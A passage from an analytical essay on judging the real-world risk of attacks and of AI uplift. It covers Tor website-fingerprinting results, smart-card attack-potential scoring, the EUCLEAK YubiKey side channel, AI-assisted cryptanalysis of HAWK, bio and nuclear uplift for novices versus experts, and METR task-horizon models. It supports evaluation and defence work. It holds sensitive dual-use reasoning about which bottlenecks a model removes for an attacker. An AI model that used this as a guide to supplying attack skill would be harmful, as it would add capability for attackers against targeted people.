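Shadbeh and colleagues argue that Cherubin and colleagues handicapped their attacker by training it to recognize the monitored sites from exit-relay traffic. An exit relay reveals the domain but not the page, so the classifier has to treat every page on a site as the same thing, even though a login page and a long article produce very different traffic. The page the victim loads may not be in the training data at all. Traffic also looks slightly different at the exit than at the entry, where the attack takes place. In the last of the 2022 experiments, some sites had as few as ten training examples.

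A real attacker can avoid these constraints by visiting the pages they care about, recording those visits at the entry and labelling them exactly. They can collect as many visits as they like and still use real traffic as the background. The poor results from artificial training data in 2022 don't refute this argument, because that classifier had no real background traffic to learn from.

Nobody can say for certain which handicap caused the poor performance, because Cherubin and colleagues destroyed their models and kept no raw traces, to protect Tor's users. The shift from exit to entry looks like a minor cause. Jansen, Wails and Johnson simulated a correction for it in *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor* (2024), but their median F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, out of 1) was still only 0.35, as Shadbeh and colleagues note. The accuracy figures for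 5, 25 and 100 sites also support this, because Cherubin and colleagues both trained and tested at the exit to get them. The coarse labels and the amount of training data are therefore the likelier causes.

However, the coarse labels are only partly a handicap. Labelling by page is clearly better if the attacker wants to know whether someone read one particular document. But to tell whether someone used a site at all, the attacker has to recognise any page the person might open, which is harder however they collect their examples. The two studies' results differ partly because the attacker has a different task in each.

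#### What the 2026 test left artificial

The monitored visits in the 2026 test were still synthetic, all generated by the researchers' automated browsers. The background visits came from other people, so a classifier could do well partly by learning to tell the researchers' browsers from everyone else's. Shadbeh and colleagues took precautions against this, such as trimming the beginning and end of each recording and using different networks for training and testing. Their figures also imply that the classifier confused one monitored page with another in only about 1% of monitored visits. Spotting automated browsers couldn't have produced that result by itself, so the pages are distinguishable. But the attack's success rate against real people, who might stop loading a page halfway or load a version that changes constantly, remains unmeasured.

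Shadbeh and colleagues reply that if clean visits are identifiable, Tor needs stronger defences. This is a fair conclusion for Tor's developers, who need to know whether a weakness exists, but estimating how many users are at risk requires the missing number.

Two other results limit how far the headline figures apply. In a separate test, the same classifier's recall fell from 95% to 58% over six months without retraining. The headline test also used traffic from before Tor introduced Conflux, a feature that splits a user's traffic between two routes. When the attacker's entry relay carried only one route, the F1 score fell from 0.939 to 0.379. But in a simulation where the attacker's relay was much faster than the others, Tor sent more of the traffic through it, and the best attack reached 88% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Conflux doesn't hinder an internet provider, which can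 observe both routes.

### The same attack with rarer targets

A base rate of 9% is high for pages that a censor or police force might care about. The formula gives a rough idea of what would happen at lower base rates. The following illustration is not a finding of the study. It treats every wrong alarm as a false positive and holds recall and the false-positive rate fixed as r changes.

The published precision and recall at r = 10 imply the false-positive rate:

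0.956 = 0.922 ÷ (0.922 + 10 × false-positive rate)

False-positive rate ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42%

At r = 1,000, precision is then:

0.922 ÷ (0.922 + 1,000 × 0.0042) ≈ 0.18, or 18%

| Unmonitored visits per monitored visit (r) | Correct alarms per 100 monitored visits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 0.4 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 92 | 4 | 96% |
| 100 | 92 | 42 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 92 | 424 | 18% |
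| 10,000 | 92 | 4,244 | 2% |

The attack finds the same 92 visits in every row, and only the number of innocent visits around them changes.

Relaxing the assumptions helps the attacker somewhat. Shadbeh and colleagues also report a precision of 0.987 at r = 1. Using both figures to separate confusion between monitored pages from unmonitored pages flagged as monitored lowers the estimated false-positive rate to about 0.34% and raises precision at r = 1,000 to about 21%. An attacker can also require more certainty before flagging a page. In one test, the classifier ran at a false-positive rate of about 0.05% and still had an error rate below 25% on most monitored pages. If its overall recall at that setting were 75%, precision at r = 1,000 would be 60%. Precision at that ratio can therefore exceed 18%, although the study's own curves also show it dropping steeply there.

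Whether 18% is good enough depends on what the attacker does with an alarm. A police force that raided a home after every alarm would be wrong more than four times out of five. But an agency that only wanted to know where to look more closely could ignore 99.5% of visits and still keep 92% of the visits to monitored pages. An alarm raises the chance that a visit was to a monitored page from about one in a thousand to more than one in six.

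Repeated visits also help the attacker. Wang modelled an attacker who used the stricter classifier and watched 1,000 page visits per person. The attacker identified 63% of the people who made one visit in 500 to a monitored page, and 99% of those who made one in 100, without wrongly identifying anyone. Real attacks may wrongly identify more people, because errors can repeat too. Someone who reads a harmless page every morning could set off an alarm each time if the page resembles a monitored one.

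### Lessons for testing AI systems

A test with more realistic traffic can still underestimate a real attacker. Cherubin and colleagues used far more realistic traffic than anyone had before, but doing so gave their attacker worse training data than a real one could have collected. Some of their other limits were justified by the need to protect Tor's users, and they acknowledged that a real adversary could do more.

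Evaluators of AI systems face the same conflict. They might build a convincing copy of a company's network and then, for safety or cost reasons, deny the AI agent internet access or stop it after a few attempts. Like weak elicitation, this can hide what a real attacker could do. These restrictions are often justified, but evaluators should report them as carefully as they report shortcuts that make the target easier. A realistic attacker doesn't guarantee a realistic target either, as the automated visits in the 2026 study show.

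When an AI system searches or sorts, the share of its reports that are right depends on how common its targets are. Suppose an AI tool flags 90% of the functions in a program that contain a serious flaw and 1% of those that don't. About 99% of its reports are right in a test with equal numbers of each, but only about 8% are right in a program with 1,000 sound functions for every flawed one. If evaluators publish the recall and the false-positive rate as well as a score on a balanced test, readers can calculate this share for whatever ratio they expect in the field.

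How much low precision hurts an attacker also depends on how easily they can check an alarm. Someone hunting for software flaws can often test each report and discard the false ones, so 8% precision may only waste computing time. Someone watching encrypted Tor traffic usually can't check whether an alarm is right.

If a gang has already decided which company to attack, the base rate doesn't matter. The gang has no targets to sort through, so its success depends on the AI agent's chance of getting into that company's network. The base rate still matters when an attacker watches one chosen person on Tor, because nearly all of that person's visits may be to pages the attacker doesn't care about. It stops mattering only if the attacker has narrowed down the possible pages by other means. An attacker who already knows that the person opened one of two pages last night faces conditions very close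 to a closed-world test, where these attacks have always done well.

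## What the attacker must already have

Many published attacks require the attacker to have already done much of the work, such as narrowing the web pages a victim might have opened down to two. Their results can be correct and still matter only to the few people able to do that work first.

An attacker may need access to the target, such as a microphone near the keyboard or, in attacks on cloud computers, a program running on the same physical machine as the victim's. They may also have to know the target's design. They need skill, equipment, money and time. Often they also have to go unnoticed, which laboratories rarely test because nobody there is trying to catch them. If they can't meet one of these requirements or find a way around it, the attack fails.

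Side-channel research often leaves out a laborious part of an attack. *Code Polymorphism Meets Code Encryption* (Morel, Couroussé and Hiscock, 2021) divides a practical attack into an analysis phase, in which the attacker learns how the target works, and an exploitation phase, in which they extract the secret. Most researchers assume full knowledge of the target, so they study only exploitation. The paper cites an attack on a digital lock in which the researchers spent most of their effort working out the hardware and software, then needed only 150 measurements to get the secret key. Someone who read only about the measurements would think the attack was far easier than it was.

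### Scoring attacks on smart cards

Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, includes a method for adding up such prerequisites. Independent laboratories try to break a product and score each attack by its "attack potential", meaning the total effort it takes. Smart cards, such as the chips in bank cards and passports, have their own version of the method. The points below come from *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published as a draft update to the rules of the EU's certification scheme. Evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card.

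| Factor | Level | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Time | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the design | Known only to particular teams at the developer | 4 | 3 |
| Equipment | Standard (up to €10,000) | 1 | 2 |
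| Equipment | Specialised (€10,000 to €200,000) | 3 | 4 |
| Equipment | Bespoke (over €200,000) | 5 | 6 |
| Samples of the card | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples of the card | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |

The full table has more levels than these. Another factor can add as many as 9 points for finding the attack if the laboratory used special test cards that outsiders would struggle to get, such as cards with known keys. In most such cases, the evaluators also estimate the effort without those cards and use the lower total. Money is not scored separately and affects the total mainly through the price of equipment.

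The evaluators add the points for both phases. If an attack totals 31 or more, the card is rated, against that attack, as resisting attackers of "High" potential. Totals of 25 to 30 correspond to Moderate, 21 to 24 to Enhanced-Basic and 16 to 20 to Basic. An attack that totals 15 or fewer leaves the card with no rating.

Some levels have no number, only the label "not practical", and any one of these puts the attack in the High band whatever the other scores are. ENISA illustrates the label with two cards. One holds only its own keys, and the operator deactivates them within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. The other holds keys shared across the whole system, which a fraudster could exploit even after the operator blocks the card, so an attack might be worthwhile even if it took a year. Two laboratories could therefore report equally sound results, one for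 an attack that takes a week and one for an attack that takes a year, and the slower attack could be the dangerous one.

The method doesn't measure how hard it is to get a particular person's card, which matters for estimating real-world risk. ENISA assumes that the attacker can buy or otherwise obtain the cards, and scores access mainly by how many the attack uses up. Stealing one person's card without their noticing therefore scores zero, because it takes only one card. That is reasonable for a certificate, since the card's maker can't control where people leave their cards. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices*, which covers other equipment, does count the "window of opportunity" an attacker needs.

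### Finding an attack and repeating it

According to ENISA, organisations that rely on certificates need to know what it takes to demonstrate an attack and what it takes to repeat it once somebody has published a script online. The smart-card version of the Common Criteria method scores these two phases separately. In the first, the finder devises the attack, proves that it works and writes instructions. In the second, a different attacker is assumed to follow those instructions on another card. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, notes in a presentation on the smart-card version that the general method combines the two phases.

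Good instructions can replace expertise. ENISA counts someone as an expert if they can devise new attacks or build one from a newly published paper, and as proficient if they can follow a detailed procedure and adjust the settings it describes. An attack that took an expert to find may therefore need only a proficient person to repeat. In the extreme case, the first attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, and repeating the attack scores zero because the instructions already contain the key.

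Time, by contrast, adds more points for repeating an attack than for finding it. Work that takes between a week and a month adds 3 points for finding and 6 for repeating, probably because the finder spends the time once, while anyone repeating the attack spends it on every card.

ENISA adds the two scores because together they make up the complete attack. The total describes the first attacker well but can mislead about later ones. An attack that is very hard to find but easy to repeat can have the same total as one that is moderately hard to find and to repeat, yet only the easily repeated attack becomes a widespread threat once someone publishes it. ENISA partly corrects for this by letting certifiers stop counting the original development effort after a certain date. It also acknowledges that full sharing is a worst-case assumption, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to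 themselves.

An AI model could make attacks easier to find by discovering new flaws, or easier to repeat by turning a research paper into instructions a technician can follow. An evaluation in which a model reproduces published attacks tests only the second ability.

### EUCLEAK

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a side-channel attack on the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug in to prove their identity when they log in to online accounts. Roche measured the electromagnetic signals from the chip inside and recovered the secret key for an account, which is enough to make a working copy of the device for that account. The flaw was in software from the chip's maker, Infineon, and went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, nearly all at the two most demanding levels of testing. Evaluators can score only the attacks they think of, so a high rating doesn't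 rule out an easier attack that nobody has found yet.

| Prerequisite | What the attack required |
|---|---|
| Access | The victim's device for a few minutes, with its case open, and the victim's password too if the device was a second login step |
| Knowledge of the design | Long study of a similar chip on a card that anyone could buy |
| Equipment and money | About €10,000, including a computer |
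| Time | Two years to find, then about a day of computing for each key |
| Freedom from detection | Repackaging the device and returning it before the owner noticed |

Roche also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000 to the cost, but he was confident that a cheaper one would have been enough. The two years include a period when the project was closed, so the work itself took less time. Swissbit, another maker whose devices had the flaw, says in its *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) that the attack also needs advanced expertise in electrical and cryptographic engineering.

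Most of these requirements are within reach of a well-funded criminal, but getting hold of the device is harder. The attacker needs it for only a few minutes, compared with about ten hours for an attack on Google's Titan key that Roche and a colleague published in 2021. An owner is much less likely to notice that the device is missing for a few minutes. But the attacker still has to open the plastic case, and when Roche tried this on two new devices, he visibly damaged both. He did not study how to repackage them convincingly.

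In *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024), Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, rated the flaw as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10. It advised people to keep their devices in their possession, deregister a lost one promptly and go on using them. Yubico had stopped using Infineon's software in new devices, but owners can't update old ones, and the company had no replacement programme. Yubico had a commercial reason to play the problem down, but Roche, who had none, also concluded that using an affected device was safer than not using one, because its main purpose is to stop phishing, in which a distant attacker tricks people into revealing their login details. EUCLEAK is useless for phishing thousands of strangers because the attacker must steal each device, so the people at risk are those worth targeting individually.

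*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt by the security consultancy NCC Group to reproduce the attack in two weeks. The team couldn't get the commercial measuring probe in time, so it built one and captured the signals that Roche had described, but it ran out of time before recovering a key. Finding the attack took two years, so getting this far in two weeks suggests that repeating it takes much less work. Exactly how much work remains unknown because the team didn't finish, and its members were professionals with a well-equipped workshop.

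### What a model can supply

A capable model could help with much of an attack like EUCLEAK by explaining the research, writing analysis software and working without breaks, but it can't give the attacker physical access to the victim's device. The bottleneck argument is that a model adds a lot of uplift only if it removes the obstacle that was holding the attacker back.

Suppose an attack needs skill and several other things. Write s for the chance that the attacker has the skill, and r for the chance that everything else is in place if they do:

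P(success) = s × r

If a model raises s from s₀ to s₁ and leaves r alone, then:

Difference = (s₁ − s₀) × r

Ratio = s₁ ÷ s₀

The other prerequisites affect the difference between the success rates with and without a model, but they cancel out of the ratio. In a hypothetical case, a model raises the chance that an attacker has the necessary skill from 10% to 60%. If everything else is in place half the time, success rises from 5% to 30%, or 250 extra successes per thousand attempts. If everything else is in place only 1% of the time, success rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, or five extra successes per thousand. Both are sixfold increases, so an evaluator who tests only the skilled part of an attack and reports a ratio can't tell them apart.

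The smart-card points give another rough idea of how much skill matters. If a model enabled a proficient attacker to do an expert's work in both phases, the total would fall by five points, which is enough to lower almost any total between 16 and 35 by at least one band. The points for samples and physical equipment would not change.

CSIS uses nuclear weapons to show that how much a model helps depends on the actor. A model might explain uranium enrichment to an ordinary person, who would still have no centrifuges or fissile material. A state with nuclear scientists and civilian reactors already has much of what it needs, and could be missing the kind of technical knowledge that a model provides.

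The simple formula fails when one prerequisite can replace another. NCC Group's engineers used skill in place of a probe they couldn't obtain, and a rich attacker can hire people with the skills they lack. A model that supplies expertise might therefore also reduce the equipment or money an attack needs, which would raise r as well as s. Evaluators should ask whether a model helps people work around a missing prerequisite before they treat it as a fixed barrier. An attacker may be able to work around a missing piece of laboratory equipment, for example, but would find it hard to do without a particular person's device.

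### HAWK

A result from July 2026 shows what can happen when skill is almost the only bottleneck. HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that would stay secure against quantum computers, had reached the third round of a US standards competition, and experts had reviewed it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one researcher at the AI company, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000 in model use.

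The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition.

The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the area of mathematics behind HAWK. Several copies of the model read the literature, tried ideas and ran experiments, while the researcher mostly advised on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. So the specialist skill came largely from the model. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), points out that the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and applies known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. That suggests the model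 contributed patient work as much as insight, which makes little difference to an attacker who lacks both.

Other models have some of the same ability. The Hacker News (2026) reports results from CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. Five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, and between six and twelve full-strength schemes in a harder tier.

The HAWK result is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't measure uplift, because nobody gave the same researcher 60 hours without the model, or gave a lattice specialist $100,000 and a week. The researcher also wasn't a novice and had a model that the public couldn't use. We can't work out a success rate from one success without knowing how many other schemes Anthropic's researchers had tried to break and how hard they had tried.

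The task also suited a model unusually well. HAWK's specification was public, so the researcher needed no stolen device or inside knowledge. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model could fail any number of times. The answer was also easy to check, because anyone can run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK and see within hours whether it recovers the key.

An attacker without expertise can use a model's work safely only if they can test it, and testing can itself take expertise. In the same project, the model found a faster attack on a reduced version of the AES encryption standard. The attack is far too slow to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking the reasoning until they were satisfied it was right. Green warns that models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. Where an attacker needs expertise to test the results, the model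 hasn't removed the skill bottleneck.

The attack did essentially no harm in the field because HAWK was not in use. Even if it had been, the attack would have been impractical against the larger keys proposed for real use. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but removed most of HAWK's efficiency advantage over its rivals. The attack's main effect was to remove a weak candidate before anyone depended on it.

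A practical attack on a widely used signature scheme would be very serious because it would have no other prerequisites. Unlike EUCLEAK, it wouldn't require physical access to anything belonging to the victim. After the first attacker had spent perhaps $100,000 finding it, the next might need only a copy of the code and a computer.

### Novices, experts and organised teams

The same model removes different bottlenecks for different people.

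| Actor | Often has | Often lacks | What a model may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Time | Skill, equipment and contacts | Explanations and plans, which the novice may be unable to check or carry out |
| Expert | Skill, and sometimes a laboratory | A technique from a neighbouring field, or spare hands | The missing technique, and faster work |
| Organised team or state | Money, equipment, people and access | Enough specialists | Specialist labour on a large scale |

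CSIS describes a study from August 2026 in which AI models designed thousands of possible genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. The researchers had specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and a laboratory to screen the results. A novice with the same designs but no way to make and test them could not have identified the 16 that worked.

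Even so, many biological evaluations concentrate on novices, as OpenAI's framework and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models do.

Critics argue that such tests overlook experts, who are the more important case. Experts know what to ask, can spot a bad answer and already have most of what a dangerous project needs, so they should be able to complete one with a model's help before novices can. If a company waits for novices to succeed before it strengthens its safeguards, experts may have had the same help for years. Some past attackers also had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

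These examples are better evidence that experts are dangerous than that AI would make them more dangerous. Someone who can already carry out an attack gains little from a model. The largest gains may go to people between beginners and experts, such as a biology graduate who has worked in a laboratory but has never done one crucial procedure. Experts also don't always benefit first, since a model limited to textbook material helps a beginner but not an expert. The critics' claim that experts benefit first is more convincing for whole projects, where experts' other resources matter, than for single questions.

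The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill huge numbers of people if they could. That makes 300 potential attackers among 300 million people, and 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. Since the first number is 1,500 times the second, a model that raised each novice's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points would add as many expected successes as one that raised each expert's chance by 30 points.

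This calculation assumes that experts are no more willing to attack than anyone else and that their attacks would do no more damage. Both assumptions could be wrong. But if novices matter because there are so many of them, a trial that finds no significant effect on novices is weak reassurance. No trial with a few hundred participants could detect a rise of 0.02 percentage points, and a rise that small could still outweigh a large effect on experts.

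Novices are easier to study, however. Researchers can recruit people with no laboratory experience, assign them to groups at random and expect the groups to be similar. Experts differ much more, since a researcher three years past a doctorate and the head of a virology laboratory may have little in common. Random assignment would even out much of this variation among a hundred or so experts, but finding that many is difficult and expensive. A cheaper design has each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it, with half of them using the model first. Researchers can then compare each expert's two results. The tasks have to be equally hard, and what people learn in the first mustn't help them much with the second. Evaluators could start with people between novice and expert, who are more numerous than specialists and have more to gain from a model.

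## How errors build up over a chain of steps

An attacker who has everything an attack needs can still fail by getting one step wrong. More steps mean more chances to fail, so a model that scores well on every step can do badly on the whole task. But this reasoning relies on assumptions that are often false, usually in ways that make it underestimate the attacker's chances.

Suppose a task has n steps, all of them necessary. The chance of completing the first two is the chance of completing the first, times the chance of completing the second once the first has succeeded. Carrying on to the last step gives the product rule:

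P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

If each p is the chance of completing a step given that every earlier step succeeded, the rule is always true. But evaluators often have only a model's success rate on each step, tested separately. To multiply those rates, they have to assume the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. They also have to assume the attacker gets one attempt at each step and has no other route to the goal.

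Under these assumptions, someone with a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps has a 35% chance of completing all ten. Someone who reads an eight-character password with 95% accuracy per character gets the whole password right 66% of the time. At 43% per character, that falls to about 0.1%. Both accuracy rates come from the keyboard studies, but Taheritajar's 43% is for whole words, so the 0.1% only illustrates the arithmetic.

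### Uplift over a whole chain

Compounding also enlarges uplift, because the ratio for the whole task is the product of the ratios for its steps.

| What the model improves | Whole task before | Whole task after | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps, from 80% to 90% | 11% | 35% | 24 points | 3.2 |
| All ten steps, from 50% to 60% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points | 6.2 |
| One weak step, from 50% to 90%, with nine others at 90% | 19% | 35% | 15 points | 1.8 |

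A small improvement on every step can therefore add more successes than a large improvement on one step. An evaluator who tested only single steps would see a 10-point gain in the top row and a 40-point gain in the bottom row, and could easily worry about the wrong model. In the middle row, the same 10-point gain per step adds few successes because the steps are still unreliable, even though the proportional increase is larger.

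### What breaks the rule

Retries make the biggest difference. If an attacker notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same 90% chance of success, both attempts at a step fail only 1% of the time. The chance of completing ten steps then rises from 35% to 90%. The gain is smaller if the attacker misses some failures or can't try again.

| Share of failures the attacker can retry | Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
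|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| Half | 94.5% | 57% |
| All | 99% | 90% |

In a laboratory, a retry usually takes only time and computing power, but in the field a failed attempt can alert a defender or use up something scarce. A test that allows retries without penalty may therefore overstate what an attacker could do. A test that allows only one attempt may understate it if a real attacker could make many.

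The chance of success also depends on when the attacker discovers an error. If failures show up only at the end, the attacker has to repeat all ten steps, and a second attempt raises the chance of success from 35% to 58%. Retrying each failed step once, straight away, raises it to 90% and adds about one step on average.

An attacker can sometimes repair an earlier mistake without starting again, but checking one's own work can also introduce new errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that prompting a model to reconsider its answers can spoil correct ones, and recommends that evaluators count both the errors repaired and the correct answers spoiled. For example, if a model gets 90% of steps right, and a review repairs half of its errors but spoils 6% of its correct steps, its accuracy falls slightly, to 89.6%.

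Steps can also succeed or fail together. If half of all targets are easy, with a 99% chance of success at each step, and half are hard, with an 81% chance, the average step succeeds 90% of the time. The attacker completes all ten steps against 90% of the easy targets and 12% of the hard ones, or 51% overall, whereas multiplying the averages would give 35%. Correlation can also hurt the attacker, for example if the speed needed to complete one step makes a mistake at the next more likely.

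Alternative routes also raise the chance of success. Two separate ten-step routes, each with a 35% chance, give a 58% chance that at least one works. If the routes share their first five steps, the chance falls to 49%, because a failure in the shared part blocks both.

If evaluators don't know how failures at different steps are related, they can learn little about the overall success rate by testing each step separately. Even with no retries or other routes, ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time could give an overall success rate anywhere from 0% to 90%. The rate is 90% if all the failures fall on the same attempts, and 0% if every attempt fails at exactly one step. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the range is much narrower, from 90% to 99%.

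### How long a task AI agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the problem by scoring whole tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model usually works several times faster than people do.

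In that study, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable, getting better at logical reasoning and tool use, and adapting to their mistakes. Greater reliability raises the chance of completing each step. When models also adapt to their mistakes, it is less safe to assume that one failure ends the attempt.

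Those figures are now out of date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

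METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

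The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

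Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that it tracks difficulty well overall, though the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A 12-hour horizon on such tasks doesn't mean a model would succeed half the time at 12-hour jobs in general, let alone at jobs that someone is trying to stop.

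### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has the same small chance of failing in each minute of human working time, whatever happened before. This is the product rule with a large number of equal steps. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

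S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks. High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

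The model fitted the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio was 0.25 and the model predicted 0.32, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. Across six AI systems, the curve fitted about as well as METR's own, which has an extra parameter, though Ord compared them on a graph without a formal statistical test.

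People didn't follow the same pattern. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so at a constant failure rate they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks (Ord prints 6.25%, apparently a slip). They actually completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but that mixing people of different ability could also produce this result.

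In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-rate model. When k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer. Estimates of k were mostly around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The value of k has a large effect on predictions away from the 50% horizon.

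| Task length | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the horizon | 92% | 82% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% |

If k is 0.6, the constant-rate model overestimates an attacker's chance of success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. A 9% chance on a task eight times the horizon is poor for an office assistant but could be enough for an attacker who can try against many targets.

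METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and their estimates of the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a single broken task could distort the result.

#### What repeated runs reveal

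A falling curve also doesn't show that a model becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. At longer lengths, nearly all the successes come from tasks with low failure rates, so the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

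Repeated attempts at the same task provide a better test. If the failure rate is constant, completing a task four times in a row is as hard as completing one that is four times as long. The task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 or 2.4. In 83% of sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

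A model's success depends heavily on which task it gets, and less on luck during the run. Zhao found some evidence that the failure rate of five leading models rises with task length, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But that evidence disappeared in a newer release of the data when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The same pattern could arise if tasks get harder for models faster than they get longer for people. Settling the question would take repeated runs of the same task cut to several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

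Retries help less when a model keeps failing the same tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If it solves those remaining tasks half the time, its overall success rate is 50% with one attempt per task, 58% with two and at most 67% with any number. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts would give 75% and ten would give 99.9%. A tenth attempt at the same obstacle often adds little unless the attacker changes the method.

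### Models misled by their own errors

A model can fail a whole task because of a bad plan, missing knowledge or a slip in carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the slips in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was a failure of execution.

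Before running the experiment, Sinha and colleagues worked out what a constant accuracy would imply. If a model completes each step with probability p and never corrects an error, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step gets through 69 steps about half the time, and one that is 99.9% accurate gets through 693 steps equally often. An improvement that barely shows on a single-step test can therefore let a model handle tasks ten times as long.

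Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best one in the main test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse than at the start even with an error-free record, so the length of the record was part of the problem. The largest models were nearly perfect with an error-free record, but they made more new errors as the share of errors in the record rose.

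When one mistake makes a model more likely to make another, its errors are not independent, and this hurts the attacker. Multiplying the model's scores from separate tests, each with a clean start, would overstate its ability to complete the whole chain.

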